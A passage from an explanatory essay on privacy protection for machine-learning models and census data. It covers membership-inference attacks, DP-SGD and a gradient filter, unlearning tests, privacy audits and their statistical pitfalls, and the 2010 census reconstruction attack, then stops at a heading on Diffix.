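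There may be no defence that does much better at this level. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) proves that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to be as accurate as possible. Suppose only one patient in a hospital's records has a certain rare disease. Nothing in the training data shows whether that record is a coding error or a real case. A model that ignores the record will misdiagnose the next patient who has the disease. If the model learns the label instead, it will probably be right about the next patient, but an attacker can then detect that the first patient was in the data.

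On CIFAR-10, the 91.1% DP-SGD model gets about 300 fewer of the 10,000 test images right than the undefended network. If most of those 300 are unusual pictures that each resemble a single training picture, no training method could get them right without exposing that training picture. Feldman's theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is like this, and Aerni and colleagues present it only as a possible explanation. The theorem also doesn't rule out using public data, which could supply the rare examples without exposing anyone in the private set.

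### Other datasets and tasks

All of these comparisons come from one dataset of small photographs. Aerni and colleagues argue that this is enough to expose mistakes in earlier evaluations, which mostly used the same dataset. The comparisons are much weaker evidence that heuristic DP-SGD is the best choice for medical records or text.

Rita and colleagues extended part of the test to CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, another collection of small images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The same version of LiRA caught these shares of mislabelled canaries:

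| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 69.2% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| DP-SGD | 12.2% | 13.9% | 4.4% |

The order is the same on all three datasets. However, Rita and colleagues compared attacks, not defences, so their results don't establish that DP-SGD does better at equal accuracy on the two new ones.

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a contrary result on genetic data, from attacks on models from a NIST challenge. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their records. Without differential privacy, the model reached about 93% accuracy. Even with a guarantee as loose as ε = 200, it reached at most 85% and the attack still worked. At ε = 10, it learned very little. The two studies differ in so many ways that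 it is hard to say why their results disagree, but a hospital can't assume that the CIFAR-10 result will hold for its own data.

### Newer defences

Modi and colleagues propose adding a filter to DP-SGD. After each pass over the data, the filter scores every record by the largest entry in its gradient and permanently drops the highest-scoring records in each class. On CIFAR-10, it drops five per class each time, or 10% of the data over 100 passes. The filter doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because a record's score depends only on that record and the current model, which DP-SGD already protects. If two datasets differ in one record, they still differ in at most one after the highest-scoring records are dropped from each.

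In a test without DP-SGD noise, the label-only attack caught 0.95% of mislabelled canaries with the filter and 28.5% with HAMP. This gap is weaker evidence for the filter than it appears, because the label-only attack is designed for defences that hide probabilities, which the filter doesn't do. Mislabelled images are also exactly what the filter is designed to detect. Modi and colleagues tried to optimise a canary to escape the filter, but it was still removed within the first 17 passes on average.

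The researchers broke the filter with a stronger attacker who controls gradients directly. The attacker plants two groups of records whose gradients cancel each other out, so when the filter removes one group, it exposes the other. The researchers couldn't reproduce this by planting ordinary inputs, and they caution that good results against current attacks do not guarantee security. Their filtered CIFAR-10 models, trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10, reached about 71% accuracy, so these results don't challenge heuristic DP-SGD at 88% accuracy or above.

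Other recent papers repeat some of the older evaluation practices. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) recommends regularisation and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) as the best compromise between privacy, accuracy and cost, but leaves measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate to future work. *TIER* (2026) presents a defence against attacks that use attribution maps, which show the parts of an input that most affected the model's answer. It may work well against those attacks, as MemGuard did against the kind of attack it was designed to stop, but that would not show that it resists other attacks. No defence in this newer work has been shown to leak less than the tuned DP-SGD models at the same accuracy.

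### Protecting one group of people with another group's data

Many empirical defences need reference data, extra records that resemble the training data. Adversarial regularisation, for example, uses them as examples of non-members when training its attack network. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that these records may also belong to people who want privacy, and that earlier evaluations rarely measured how exposed the records were.

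Suppose a hospital borrows a neighbouring hospital's records as reference data. A defence could make the first hospital's patients harder to detect by letting the model memorise more about the neighbour's patients. Kaplan and colleagues showed that this can change how defences compare. They built a variant of adversarial regularisation that exposed the training data less than the original did at every level of accuracy. By that measure the variant was better, but once they also attacked the reference data, they could no longer say which version was better without deciding whose privacy mattered more.

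Kaplan and colleagues then tried a very simple alternative, which trains on both datasets with a chosen weight for each. Giving the reference data more weight makes the model fit those records more closely and the training data less closely, so the developer has to state openly how to divide the risk. In nearly all settings, this method beat the established defences that use reference data, even when the reference data were public. The evaluation mostly used threshold attacks like those of Song and Mittal and compared average attack accuracy, so the results don't show how exposed the most unusual person in either dataset would be.

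### Removing a record after training

A patient who withdraws consent may want the hospital to remove their record from a model it has already trained. Retraining without the record does this exactly, but takes a lot of computation for large models. Inexact unlearning methods adjust the existing model, for example by taking training steps that raise its error on the record and then training on the remaining data to restore the accuracy this loses. These methods usually have no formal guarantee, so they are empirical defences for people who ask for their data to be removed.

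*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called RULI. The attacker sees only the final model and has to tell whether a record was in the training data and then unlearned, or was never there. To do this, the attacker trains 90 shadow models, runs the unlearning method on them, and compares their outputs on the record in each case. LiRA works the same way, but compares models trained on the record with models trained without it.

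Most earlier tests had asked models to unlearn random images. Naderloui and colleagues also chose 600 images that LiRA had found easy to detect, mixed them with 600 safe ones, and measured leakage on the exposed images only. These are the true positive rates on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 1%:

| Unlearning method | Random images | Exposed images |
|---|---|---|
| GA+ (raises the error on the records, then retrains briefly on the rest) | 7% | 22.8% |
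| NegGrad+ (does both at once) | 4% | 18.5% |
| Scrub (pushes the model away from its old answers) | 3% | 8.5% |
| ℓ1 Sparse (deletes small parameters, then retrains briefly) | 1% | 1.9% |

Each figure comes from one run with a few hundred targets, so an FPR of 1% allows only a handful of false positives and small differences mean little. Over ten runs, the TPR against Scrub averaged 11.8%. The choice of targets mattered more than the attack. U-LiRA, an earlier test of individual records, takes its targets at random from one class and reached a TPR of 1.1% against Scrub. RULI's attack reached only 1.7% on those targets, while U-LiRA's attack reached 8.6% on the exposed images.

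Mixing exposed and safe images also made unlearning harder. The TPR was 6% when GA+ unlearned only exposed images and 22.8% when it unlearned the mixture. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging gradients over a mixed batch produces too weak an update for the images that need it most. A hospital that saves up deletion requests and processes them together would face much the same problem. Outside images, the TPR reached 54% for small language models that had to unlearn seven-token sequences.

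ℓ1 Sparse looks like the safest method, but it harms people who never asked to leave. Naderloui and colleagues checked accuracy on exposed images that were supposed to stay in the model. A model retrained from scratch classified 96% of them correctly, compared with 81% after NegGrad+, 70% after Scrub, 63% after GA+ and only 45% after ℓ1 Sparse. If hospital records behave the same way, deleting some patients with these methods could make the model worse at recognising the rare conditions of those who remain.

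## Attacks on models that carry a proof: audits and what they found

A privacy audit is an attack experiment that gives a statistical lower bound on a procedure's true ε. Researchers audit models that already have a proof because the proof may allow for far more leakage than really occurs, and because the code may not do what the proof assumes. If the audited bound is higher than the claimed ε, the claim is false, but the claim may still be false when the bound falls below it, because a better attack might have raised the bound.

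### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Differential privacy limits every attacker to TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. An auditor measures the two rates and solves for ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a hospital claims ε = 2 for its model, and an attack identifies 30% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, the true ε is at least the natural logarithm of the ratio of these rates, ln(30/0.1) ≈ 5.7, so the hospital's claim is wrong. At ε = 2, no attack with that false positive rate could identify more than 0.74% of members.

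This calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor can only estimate them. In the standard method, the auditor trains many models with a canary in the data and many without it, using fresh noise each time, and counts how many the attack flags as trained on the canary. Say there are 1,000 models of each kind, and the attack flags 300 of those trained with the canary and none of the others. If the FPR were exactly zero, ε would be infinite. However, an attack with a true FPR of 0.3% will also make no false positives in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the auditor can say only that the FPR is below about 0.3%. The bound is then ln(0.30/0.003), or 4.6. The TPR is also uncertain and could be as low as 27.6%, which lowers the bound to 4.5.

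The number of models also limits what an audit can detect. With 200 of each kind, an audit can't establish an ε above 4.2, even if its attack never makes a mistake. Confirming that a procedure leaks as much as ε = 8 allows would take such an attack and about 9,000 models of each kind.

Many auditors avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker's task is exactly as hard as telling apart two normal curves of equal width. One pair of error rates then fixes the distance between the curves, which fixes the TPR at every FPR. In the example, a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 0.3% puts the curves 2.2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 11 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 4.6 without the assumption. The assumption is natural for DP-SGD, which adds normal noise, but it can fail. Modi and colleagues give one counterexample with randomly sampled batches and another with an attacker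 who sees only the final result, and both conditions are common in practice. Unless the auditor can justify the assumption, the higher ε is only an estimate.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

An attack gives each model a score, and the auditor has to decide which scores count as "in". Many auditors try a range of thresholds on the same models and report the highest bound. Some thresholds do well by luck, so this bound tends to overstate the leakage.

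In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recomputed the results of earlier audits to measure the effect of selection bias. Uncorrected lower bounds exceeded the proven upper bound up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. Nobody had noticed because most audits fall so far short of the proven ε that an inflated figure still looks plausible. A regulator who relied on such an audit could wrongly accuse a hospital of breaking its privacy guarantee.

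The simplest correction is to choose the threshold on some of the models and measure the error rates on the others. Modi and colleagues report their audits with and without this correction. The table shows the results for one audit of DP-SGD with a proven ε of 10 on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. The canary was a blank image, and they trained 400 models.

| Statistical method | Audited ε |
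|---|---|
| Normal curves assumed, threshold chosen on the test models | 3.71 |
| Normal curves assumed, threshold chosen on a separate half | 1.58 |
| No assumption, threshold chosen on the test models | 1.07 |
| No assumption, threshold chosen on a separate half | 0.18 |

Only the last method is fully valid, and it gives a twentieth of the first figure. An audited ε therefore means very little unless the auditor explains how they calculated it.

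### How close audits come to the proven ε

In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker as much power as the proof allows. The attacker sees the model after every training step and can choose the canary's gradient directly, without having to find a record that produces it. Modi and colleagues describe the results of this line of work as nearly tight, with some audited values within 30% of the proven ε. A better proof therefore can't make the guarantee of DP-SGD much stronger against this attacker.

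These audits used the normal-curve assumption and chose thresholds without a correction. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that choosing thresholds this way is "technically not valid" but said it had become common. Their conclusion is probably still right for an attacker who sees every step, since that is where the normal-curve assumption is most plausible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

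A hospital that publishes only the finished model faces a weaker attacker. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) also got nearly tight results in this setting, though their attacker could still choose the canary's gradients. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) got similar results with an ordinary planted image, but they chose the model's starting parameters to help the attack. With standard starting parameters, the gap between the audited and proven ε is much wider. Modi and colleagues audited models with a proven ε of 10 using several kinds of canary, and even with the generous statistical method, the highest audited ε for a single canary was about 4 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10. This might mean that the finished model leaks less than the proof allows, or that nobody has found the best canary.

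Training hundreds of copies of a large language model to audit it is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proposed an audit that needs only one. The auditor creates several hundred canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether it joins the training data, and trains the model once. The attacker then guesses which canaries were included and may skip the uncertain ones. Because the coin is fair, at a given ε a guess is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, ignoring δ. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the raw estimate of ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Allowing for luck, the true success rate could be as low as 83.6%, which gives a lower bound on ε of 1.6.

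Auditing with one training run takes little compute, but the bounds tend to be loose. Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, trained one model with a proven ε of 10, and got an audited ε of 0.20. Even 0.20 may be too high, because they searched for the number of guesses that gave the highest bound, which Dorseuil and colleagues identify as another form of the threshold problem.

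### Errors in code and in proofs

Audits are probably most useful for checking software. A proof covers an algorithm on paper, and a small error in the code can break the guarantee. But an audit that looks only at a program's final output may need a huge number of runs, and it doesn't locate the fault when it detects a violation. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) therefore inspect the program while it runs, which they call grey-box auditing.

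The tool checks that a differentially private program uses the raw data only in steps that add noise, and that everything else in the program depends only on the noisy results.

1. It runs the program on one dataset and records every noisy result.
2. It runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset, but replaces each new noisy result with the recorded one.
3. It compares the two runs. The noisy results are identical, so any code that is supposed to see only those results must behave identically. A difference means that raw data have leaked into it.
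4. It compares what went into each noise step. Suppose the program assumes that one patient can add at most 30 days to the total time spent in hospital. If the two totals differ by 90, the program is adding too little noise.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, SmartNoise SDK and Diffprivlib, and found 13 privacy violations. Developers can run the check with little compute whenever they change their code. It covers only the datasets they try, so a pass doesn't prove that the code is correct.

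A rounding step in Opacus can also break the privacy guarantee on small datasets. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier audit of such datasets, in which the library reported an ε of about 1.2 and the auditors measured about 2.5. Recent versions divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size, rounded down. With 199 patients and a sampling probability of 1%, the expected size is 1.99, which rounds down to 1. Adding one more patient raises it to 2, which halves every update. Adding the 50,000th patient only changes the divisor from 499 to 500, and the auditors found that the reported ε was accurate on large datasets.

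The corrected analysis that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 concerns the same division. Earlier audits, including those by Nasr and colleagues and by Steinke and colleagues, missed the problem because they tested DP-SGD without the division. Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations with the division included, and all four leaked more than their developers claimed. They compared datasets of four and five images and repeated a single training step 10,000 times. Going from four records to five can shrink the spread of the noise by 20%, and with 20,000 parameters an attacker can estimate that spread to within about 0.5%.

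Real models are trained on far more than five images, but the method is too slow for larger datasets, so Wang and colleagues rely on theory for those. For a single step on 60,000 images, their formulas still give three of the four implementations a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed, while the fourth comes close to its claim. They have not demonstrated an attack at that scale.

The usual proof also assumes that each record joins each batch at random, independently of the others. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut them into batches of equal size, which is faster. Every record then appears exactly once in each pass, so an attacker knows that the target took part in that pass. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that some developers shuffle their data but report the ε for random sampling, which can understate the privacy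 loss. The practice remains common because random sampling is hard to do efficiently for large language models.

### The same ε with very different leakage

Two models with the same valid ε can leak very different amounts of information about their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD to fine-tune language models, that is, to train existing models further on new data. In one experiment, the data were synthetic profiles of invented authors, and the secret was the genre each author wrote in. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, with 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate (the size of each step), adjusting the noise each time to keep ε the same. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in performance, then asked them what genre each author wrote in.

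At ε = 8, some models revealed more than 80% of the genres and others revealed almost none. Hu and colleagues found similar variation in GPT-2 models trained on Enron emails, where the secrets were details such as phone numbers. The variation increased with model size, dataset size and ε.

The learning rate had the strongest effect on leakage, although the privacy accountant doesn't use it. The accountant assumes an attacker who sees every update and can divide out the step size. An attacker who can only query the finished model can't do that, and larger steps leave more of the data in it. Larger steps, larger batches and longer training also tend to make the model more accurate, so a developer who tunes for accuracy at a fixed ε will usually increase the leakage without noticing. Because leakage depends on these settings as well as on ε, a regulator can't test one model at ε = 8, find it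 safe and approve every model with a smaller ε.

These results are consistent with the proof. The unit of privacy was one training sample, but the dataset with the widest range contained four paraphrased versions of the original profiles. The guarantee for a fact that appears in all four was therefore ε = 32 at best.

An audit could in principle show the hospital which of its models leaks least, but it didn't do this for the models Hu and colleagues tested. They audited their models with a strong method for language models and compared the audited ε with the share of secrets each model revealed. The correlation was −0.13, close to none. The audited ε was much more closely related to the model's performance. Hu and colleagues can't say whether the audit was too weak to measure the true ε, or whether the true ε has little to do with this kind of memorisation.

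Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, asked whether the method of fine-tuning matters too. They used models whose original training data are public, mainly Pythia 1B, and adapted them to six datasets. Four datasets resembled the original training data, and two did not. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, LoRA trains a small set of added ones, prefix tuning trains extra inputs that steer the model, and head fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The attacker had trained a shadow model in the same way on similar data. These are the average AUCs of the membership attack:

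| Method | Similar data, ε = 8 | Similar data, ε = 0.1 | Different data, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Head fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that leakage is higher when the private data resemble the original training data, and that LoRA is the safest choice overall. LoRA often leaked less than other methods that performed about equally well. On GitHub code, the AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning when both predicted the text equally well.

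However, the figures for ε = 0.1 are too high to measure what the training leaked. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 holds and chance alone decides which records are members, no attack can have an expected AUC above about 0.525. Seven of the eight averages at ε = 0.1 exceed that limit, and two are above 0.7. Either the training code did not deliver the stated guarantee, or the test was flawed, perhaps because the members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to the training. A flawed test seems more likely, since making ε 80 times smaller barely changed the results for full and head fine-tuning on similar data. In a separate test, Marek and colleagues planted canaries and tried to extract them from the models. At ε = 0.1, this attack did little better than random guessing.

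The same flaw could affect the results at ε = 8, so the benchmark is weak evidence about which method is safest. It does show how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker has. When the attacker had no shadow model and could compare only with the original public model, the average AUC at ε = 8 fell to 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for different data.

### Keeping the proof and lowering the audited value

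If the proven ε doesn't determine how much a model leaks, a developer could try to reduce the measured leakage while keeping the proof. Modi and colleagues do this with their filter, which drops the records with the most extreme gradients after each pass over the data. They propose treating the audited ε as a target, alongside accuracy and the proven ε.

In their main tests they trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without. The proven ε was 10 with or without the filter.

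| Canary | Data | Audited ε, DP-SGD | Audited ε, filtered DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image built from the rarest patterns in the data | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image built from the rarest patterns in the data | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

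The filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings. The exception was a set of shopping records at ε = 10, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

Modi and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may leak less than the theory predicts, or that current audits may miss some of the leakage. They don't claim to know which is right. They hope that researchers who design audits will look for attacks that defeat the filter, since nearly all audits so far have targeted ordinary DP-SGD.

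The audits are also too noisy to settle the question. With a blank image as the canary on CIFAR-10, the generous statistical method gave an audited ε of 0.46 for ordinary DP-SGD and between 0 and 1.39 for filtered models, depending on the filter's settings. The strict method gave zero on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network even without the filter. A zero could mean that the model leaks nothing or that the audit is too weak to detect a leak.

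There is also good reason to suspect that the audit has a blind spot, because the filter removes records that look like canaries. Once the canary is gone, the audit has little left to detect, whatever the model has learned about everyone else. The filter can also create leakage. In the attack that broke it, which used cancelling gradients, the audited ε for the whole planted group was 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it.

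Modi and colleagues looked for leakage about other records by training 1,000 models on MNIST and auditing every training image in addition to the canary. Even the most exposed of the other images gave a much lower value than the canary had without the filter, and with the strict method that value fell to zero. This is some reassurance against the onion effect, in which removing exposed records exposes others, but MNIST is an easy dataset with few unusual images.

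Optimising for the audit risks repeating the problem with MemGuard, whose developers tuned it against the kind of attack they then used to test it. Developers who compete for a low audited ε will tend to find methods that defeat the known audits, whether or not those methods protect anyone. Unlike MemGuard, the filter has a proven ε that still holds if the audits miss leaks, but a proven ε of 10 guarantees very little. The filter would be more convincing as an addition to a model with a proven ε of 1 or 2, where the proof alone gives real protection.

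Lowering a model's audited ε often disadvantages people with unusual records. Modi and colleagues tested the filter on images of coloured digits, where most images in each class had one colour and a minority had the other. When the minority made up 25% of a class, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the minority images and about 1% of the majority images. At 5%, it removed more than a fifth of the minority images, and at 0.5%, all of them. Without the filter, a canary from the minority had an audited ε of 1.15 and one from the majority had 0.04, so the filter was removing the images that most needed protection. In a hospital, a similar filter could protect patients with a rare disease by removing their records, but the model would then learn almost nothing about the disease.

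## Deployed statistical systems: the United States census and Diffix

Most of the defences described so far have been tested only on research datasets, but two others protected real people's data for years and eventually faced serious attacks. The US Census Bureau relied on swapping for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 counts, and the German company Aircloak sold Diffix, a system that lets analysts query a confidential database.

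### How swapping protected the 2010 census

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to publish statistics about the population and to keep each person's answers confidential. In 2010 it counted 308.7 million people and published more than 150 billion statistics about them, many for single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. Some blocks have only one resident.

Before making any tables, Bureau staff picked out households that were unusual for their area and swapped their locations with those of households elsewhere. A block's tables might therefore describe a family that lived somewhere else. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) show in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that the swapping was light. The swapped file matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity for 96.4% of people, but for only 74% in blocks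 with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau swapped the most.

The Bureau didn't consider the swapped file safe to publish. It released individual records only as a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Its tables had no such limits, because statisticians generally assumed that combining people into counts protected them enough.

### Rebuilding the records from the tables

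Sometimes the counts reveal a person's record without any computation. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. One table lists that person as white, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as non-Hispanic. Together, the three tables give his complete record, which no single one of them contains.

For larger blocks, each published count gives an equation that the unknown records must satisfy. Abowd and colleagues used standard optimisation software to find records that fit every equation from 34 sets of tables covering sex, age, race and ethnicity. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, exactly one set of records fits, and the same is true of 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can use the published tables alone to check that a block has only one solution. Across the country, no two solutions could differ in more than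 20.1% of their records.

*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that the Bureau was reconstructing the swapped file, so the certainty about those 97 million records does not extend to the answers people gave. Even so, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched an original record when Abowd and colleagues compared age groups, and 46.6% did when they compared exact ages.

### Putting names to the records

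The reconstructed records have no names, so the Bureau's simulated attacker added them from another source:

1. The attacker buys a commercial file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The Bureau used data that it had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011.
2. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as a person in the file.
3. The attacker attaches the race and ethnicity in that record to the person's name.
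4. The Bureau checks the result against the confidential answers. An outside attacker couldn't do this, but could estimate the success rate with a small survey.

The attacker made 166.1 million such links, of which 68.5 million (41%) were right. The commercial file was poor, with only 37% of its entries matching a census response on person, block, sex and age group. When the names and addresses came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with excellent data, 208.5 million of 267.8 million links (78%) were right.

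These figures refine estimates that the Bureau had been releasing since 2019. The best-known early estimate was 52 million people, which the Georgetown Center for Children and Families repeated in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). A later estimate, for an attacker with accurate data, was 179 million. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the committee that sets the Bureau's confidentiality policy concluded from the simulated attack that swapping gave far less protection than intended.

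### Is the attack better than guessing?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2022 that chance alone could produce match rates like the Bureau's. Paul Francis, who designed Diffix, similarly argued that most blocks are fairly uniform, so an attacker who assumes that everyone has the block's most common race and ethnicity will usually be right.

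Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let one record match many people, which inflates the success of guessing. But their own comparison, using the commercial file, supports much of the criticism:

| Method | Correct, everyone linked | Correct, most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 3.3% |
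| Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 20.9% |

Across everyone, the simplest guess beats the reconstruction. The Bureau's headline numbers of 52 million and more are therefore poor evidence of a leak.

The Bureau's better argument, which also underlies differential privacy, is that only what an attacker learns from a person's own record counts as a leak. Lincoln County, West Virginia, is 96.7% white, so anyone can guess a resident's race without seeing that resident's census form. The right test is therefore how well an attack works on people who differ from their neighbours.

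The last column of the table covers the clearest cases, people whose race or ethnicity differs from that of most of their block, who are the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block's tables fit only one set of records. With the commercial file, the attacker made guesses about 587,000 of these people, and 560,000 of the guesses were correct. With excellent data, 2.3 million of 2.4 million were correct. A looser definition includes everyone who differs from the majority in a block of under 100 people. It covers 23.8 million people, and more than half of the attacker's guesses about them were correct.

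The 95.4% figure also has a weakness, because Abowd and colleagues used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An outside attacker would have to choose people who look different in the reconstructed records. Some of them would belong to households that the Bureau had swapped into the block, so the attacker's success rate could be lower than 95.4%.

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau's calculation shows that this objection doesn't apply to the 70% of blocks with a single solution, and limits how much it can matter elsewhere. With Josep Domingo-Ferrer, Muralidhar also argued that reconstruction differs from re-identification, since a rebuilt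 record has no name on it. The Bureau accepts that reconstruction alone isn't disclosure, and did the linking to find out how much further an attacker could get.

I think the Bureau is right that the problem exists and the critics are right about its size. Abowd and colleagues used only a fraction of the published tables. Even if race and ethnicity may seem harmless, other tables cover household relationships, from which an attacker might learn that a child is adopted or that a couple is of the same sex.

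### The system for 2020

The Bureau compared three replacements by applying each to the 2010 answers and running the same attack with the commercial file:

| Protection | Records matching the original | Correct, most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Differentially private system for 2020 | 36.6% | 21.7% |

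Swapping half the country's households would have badly damaged the data, and the attacker would still have been right three times out of four. With the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing in proportion to the block's mix.

The Bureau set ε for the 2020 redistricting file at 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. The ε of 10.6 in the earlier discussion of attack risk covers only the state-level data. Under the plain definition of differential privacy, ε = 17.14 lets one person's record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 28 million, which rules out almost nothing. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, rather than for the strength of the guarantee.

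The case for the 2020 system therefore rests largely on the attack experiment, as does the case for heuristic DP-SGD. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* notes that differential privacy doesn't control the percentage of records an attacker reconstructs, so the proof does not imply the measured fall from 95.4% to 21.7%. The attack was designed for tables without noise, and an attacker who adapted it to the new system might do better.

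Users lost accuracy mainly in small areas. The Bureau added no noise to state populations. When it ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data, only 8% of records in blocks with fewer than ten people matched an original record, compared with 74% under swapping. In blocks of 1,000 or more, the figures were 77% and 99%. These percentages exaggerate the errors most users see, because much of the noise cancels out when they combine blocks into a town or a voting district. Abowd and colleagues cite two studies that found the data fit for redistricting.

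Even so, early tests of the new system alarmed many users, and Alabama sued to stop it. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the case was eventually dropped and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data. Swapping had distorted the data too, but the Bureau had kept the details secret, so nobody outside could tell by how much. Nanayakkara and Hullman warn that users may lose trust in an agency that openly adds noise, especially if its earlier methods were secret.

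### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Under the order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the preferred method is coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding or grouping. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau explains that the ban also covers synthetic data and swapping, the method the bureau used for the 2010 census.

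The ban also rules out a formal guarantee for the 2030 census. Coarsening and withholding involve no randomness, so they can only be empirical defences. Whether they work will depend on how much detail the Bureau removes. The 2010 tables already grouped ages into ranges at block level, but one table used 23 ranges and another gave single years up to 20, so the attacker could combine them to get 38 age groups.

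The Department says that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Its spokesperson didn't give NPR any examples. Several groups object:

- **Data users.** The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), expects less privacy, less usable data, or both. It says that noise often gives more accurate figures than rounding, and that even county data may be hard to publish in places like Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people.
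- **The designer of the 2020 system.** John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.
- **Tax researchers.** Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau back towards its standards for the 1980 census.

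Census Bureau officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, as Talking Points Memo reported in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

The courts have not settled whether the Census Bureau may use differential privacy. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, challenged the 2020 system in 2025, but a three-judge court ruled that the suit came too late. According to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), the group dropped its challenge to differential privacy when it refiled, and now objects to how the Bureau fills in missing people.

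In late 2026 the order is still in force and the design of the 2030 census is undecided. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* that the administration has proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity and to leave out noncitizens without green cards. Without those questions, nobody could repeat the Bureau's attack in its original form, but the census would still hold household facts that people might want to keep private.

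Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026), published before the election, Talking Points Memo explains that Trump could veto a bill reversing the changes. Congress would have a better chance if it attached conditions to the Bureau's funding.

### Diffix and noise that stays the same

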